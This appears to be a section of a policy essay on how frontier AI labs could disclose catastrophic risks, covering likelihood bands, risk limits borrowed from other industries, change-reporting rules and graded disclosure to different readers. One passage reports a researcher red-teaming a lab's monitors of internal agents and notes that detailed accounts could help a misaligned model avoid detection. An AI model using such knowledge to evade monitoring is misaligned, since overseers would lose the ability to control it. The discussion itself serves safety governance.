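No experiment can directly establish a probability of 1 in a million. In practice, a lab would avoid the duty to disclose by showing that the model gives no useful help, for instance by having skilled testers use it with the safeguards switched off and finding that they got nothing beyond what a textbook offers. The regulator would have to specify which tests count, or each lab would choose one that is easy to pass.

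The main objection is that labs would warn too often. Suppose they disclose 20 separate risks, each with a yearly probability of 0.1%. On average, one of the 20 disasters would happen every 50 years, so the public would hear many warnings, almost never see one come true, and might reasonably stop listening. SIFMA reports that cyber disclosures under Item 106 have grown so similar that they hide what is specific to each company. SIFMA represents companies that want Item 106 removed, but copied risk factors show the same tendency.

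The requirement for evidence limits the number of warnings, as it does under the European standards, but the content of a warning also matters. Item 106 requires companies to describe their processes, and lawyers can copy those descriptions from a competitor. A rule that required the test result, the safeguard and the date would be harder to satisfy with copied text.

### Likelihood bands

A lab that has to give one number must decide how to combine its experts' estimates. If two experts estimate a risk at 0.01% and 1%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is 0.1%. With a disclosure threshold of 0.2%, the lab would disclose the risk if it used the ordinary average but not if it used the geometric mean.

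A disclosure threshold for catastrophic AI risk could use probability bands. The British government's National Risk Register already uses five, but its lowest band covers every probability below 0.2%, which is too broad for rare catastrophes. Bands that each span a factor of ten would fit better.

| Band | Added probability per year | Expected deaths per year if an attack kills 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
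| 1 | Below 0.001% | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Above 1% | More than 1,000 |

> A lab must report every band that its evidence cannot rule out, and must disclose the risk if any of these is band 3 or higher. (Author's wording, including the bands)

The lab in the example would report bands 3 and 4 and disclose the risk. Readers would see that the experts disagree by a factor of up to 100, which a single figure would hide.

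A lab that reports risk in bands can still choose its experts. If it consults only people who put the risk in band 2, it reports band 2 and says nothing more. To guard against this, someone other than the lab would have to pick at least some of the experts, or the lab would have to name those it consulted so that others could see who was missing.

### Numerical limits from other industries

Safety regulators in other industries sometimes state how much risk is too much. American nuclear regulators use a 1 in 10,000 chance per year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. This equals the lowest estimate for the attack capability, though a damaged core often kills nobody. A failure that would destroy an airliner must normally have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

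Copying such a number is hard because limits apply to different things. One kind caps each person's risk of death. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and could kill any 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people, it adds about 1 in 8 million to each person's annual risk of death. Many safety regulators would consider that negligible. A limit on individual risk would therefore allow a 1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths, because so many people share the danger.

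Limits on large accidents work better. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. The attack capability would fall within this limit on the lowest estimate and exceed it on the highest. But the limit is for accidents that kill at least 50 people, and 100,000 deaths are 2,000 times as many. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes 1 in 10 million a year, and even the lowest estimate is 1,000 times too high.

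These limits determine what is acceptable, and disclosure should start earlier:

> A regulator sets the highest acceptable yearly probability for a given number of deaths, and a lab must disclose any risk that may exceed one-tenth of it. (Author's wording)

With the limit of 1 in 5,000, disclosure starts at 0.002%, and every expert's estimate is above that.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They advise labs to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

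Under the formula N × a × u, if two groups a year would try an attack and 5% of them would get the model's help, a limit of 0.01% means the model may raise a group's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. To be 95% confident that volunteers using the model succeed less than 0.1% of the time, a lab would have to test about 3,000 of them and see every one fail. No lab is likely to run such a trial for each model. The limit is still useful because it shows that a trial with 30 people can't establish safety, even if all of them fail.

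Labs could also evade a limit that applies to each model separately. If the limit were 0.01% of added risk per model, a lab could release ten versions that each add 0.009%, for a total of 0.09%. A company-wide limit would prevent this, but ten companies could still add the same total between them.

### Reporting a sharp change

People who disagree about the level of a risk may still agree that it has risen. A lab could therefore have to report changes:

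> A lab must report within 15 days if its highest plausible estimate of a catastrophic risk is at least ten times the last estimate it reported. (Author's wording)

If the lab's highest estimate for its previous model was 0.05%, the new figure of 1% is 20 times as high, and the lab must report it. If the previous figure was 0.3%, the increase is only about threefold, and the lab doesn't have to report it even though the risk is large. The rule therefore works only alongside one based on the absolute level of risk. Anthropic's promise to report within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds also depends on an increase in risk, but Anthropic decides what "significantly" means.

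The words "it reported" mean that a lab can't avoid disclosure by raising its estimate in steps smaller than tenfold. Suppose the estimate triples with each new model, from 0.01% to 0.03%, 0.09% and 0.27%. If the lab last reported 0.01%, it must report again at 0.27%, which is 27 times that figure, even though no single step was a tenfold increase.

The SEC first proposed that its cyber rule require companies to consider whether immaterial incidents were material together, then dropped the idea. The final rule covers a "series of related" events, and the banking groups complain that it is unclear which events count as related or over what period. A fixed multiple is less open to dispute, but a lab can avoid it by making no estimates, so the law would also have to require estimates at set intervals.

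### Different information for different readers

Some objections to wider disclosure weaken if labs don't disclose everything to the public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that labs send different information to governments, other developers and independent experts. All three would learn about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Commercially sensitive information about how labs build and train their models would go only to governments.

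Under this proposal, the lab would report the attack capability because it belongs to a listed category of information, regardless of how likely an attack is. Such a low threshold suits reports to officials better than disclosures to the public, because officials can investigate a weak warning without alarming anyone.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that labs use for their own research and operations. Under its proposal, a lab would report what these models can do, how long they work without human direction, how it has tested its safeguards, and who has access. The lab would publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders. These disclosures matter if the lab in the example keeps its model internal, since an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal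 it.

The two proposals combine into one scheme.

| Reader | What the lab would disclose about the attack capability |
|---|---|
| Government | The full test results, the type of weapon, known weaknesses in the safeguards, and how the lab trained the model |
| Other labs and independent experts | The test results and safeguards, without commercially sensitive training details |
| Public and investors | The kind of harm, the likelihood bands, and whether an outsider has checked the safeguards |

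The third row is the author's wording, since neither paper proposes likelihood bands.

Labs will object that such reports reveal commercial secrets. Competitors could learn about a lab's research strategy, for example, from the share of computing power it devotes to internal models. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough or delayed figures and giving the exact ones to outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements. They add that secrecy isn't always essential, since Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. They accept that no arrangement fully protects a lab's reputation if regulators dislike what they find. But this risk to reputation is a poor reason for secrecy, because the finding may be what regulators need to know.

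Sharing information can also make a lab safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing a detailed account of those systems would be riskier, because hackers or a misaligned model trying to avoid detection could use it.

To discourage free riding, Kolt and colleagues would give information only to developers that contribute some. This gives labs a reason to join, but a new or careless developer that stays out would miss the warnings it may need most. An urgent warning about a flaw in widely used safeguards should probably go to everyone.

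Graded disclosure depends heavily on the government that receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues want it to be secure, technically competent, independent, and able to act, and they acknowledge that governments would have to build much of this capacity. The banking groups make the related argument that sensitive cyber details belong in confidential reports to regulators. This argument has some force for banks because government examiners already inspect them. American frontier labs have no comparable supervisor, so reports that went only to officials might go unchecked.

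Confidential reports also increase the number of people who know something that could move a lab's share price. Officials, evaluators and staff at competing labs would learn of the attack capability before investors did. One response to the SEC's cyber proposal recommended banning insiders from trading after a company decides that an incident is material and before it discloses the incident. A graded system for AI would need a similar ban covering everyone who receives the early reports.
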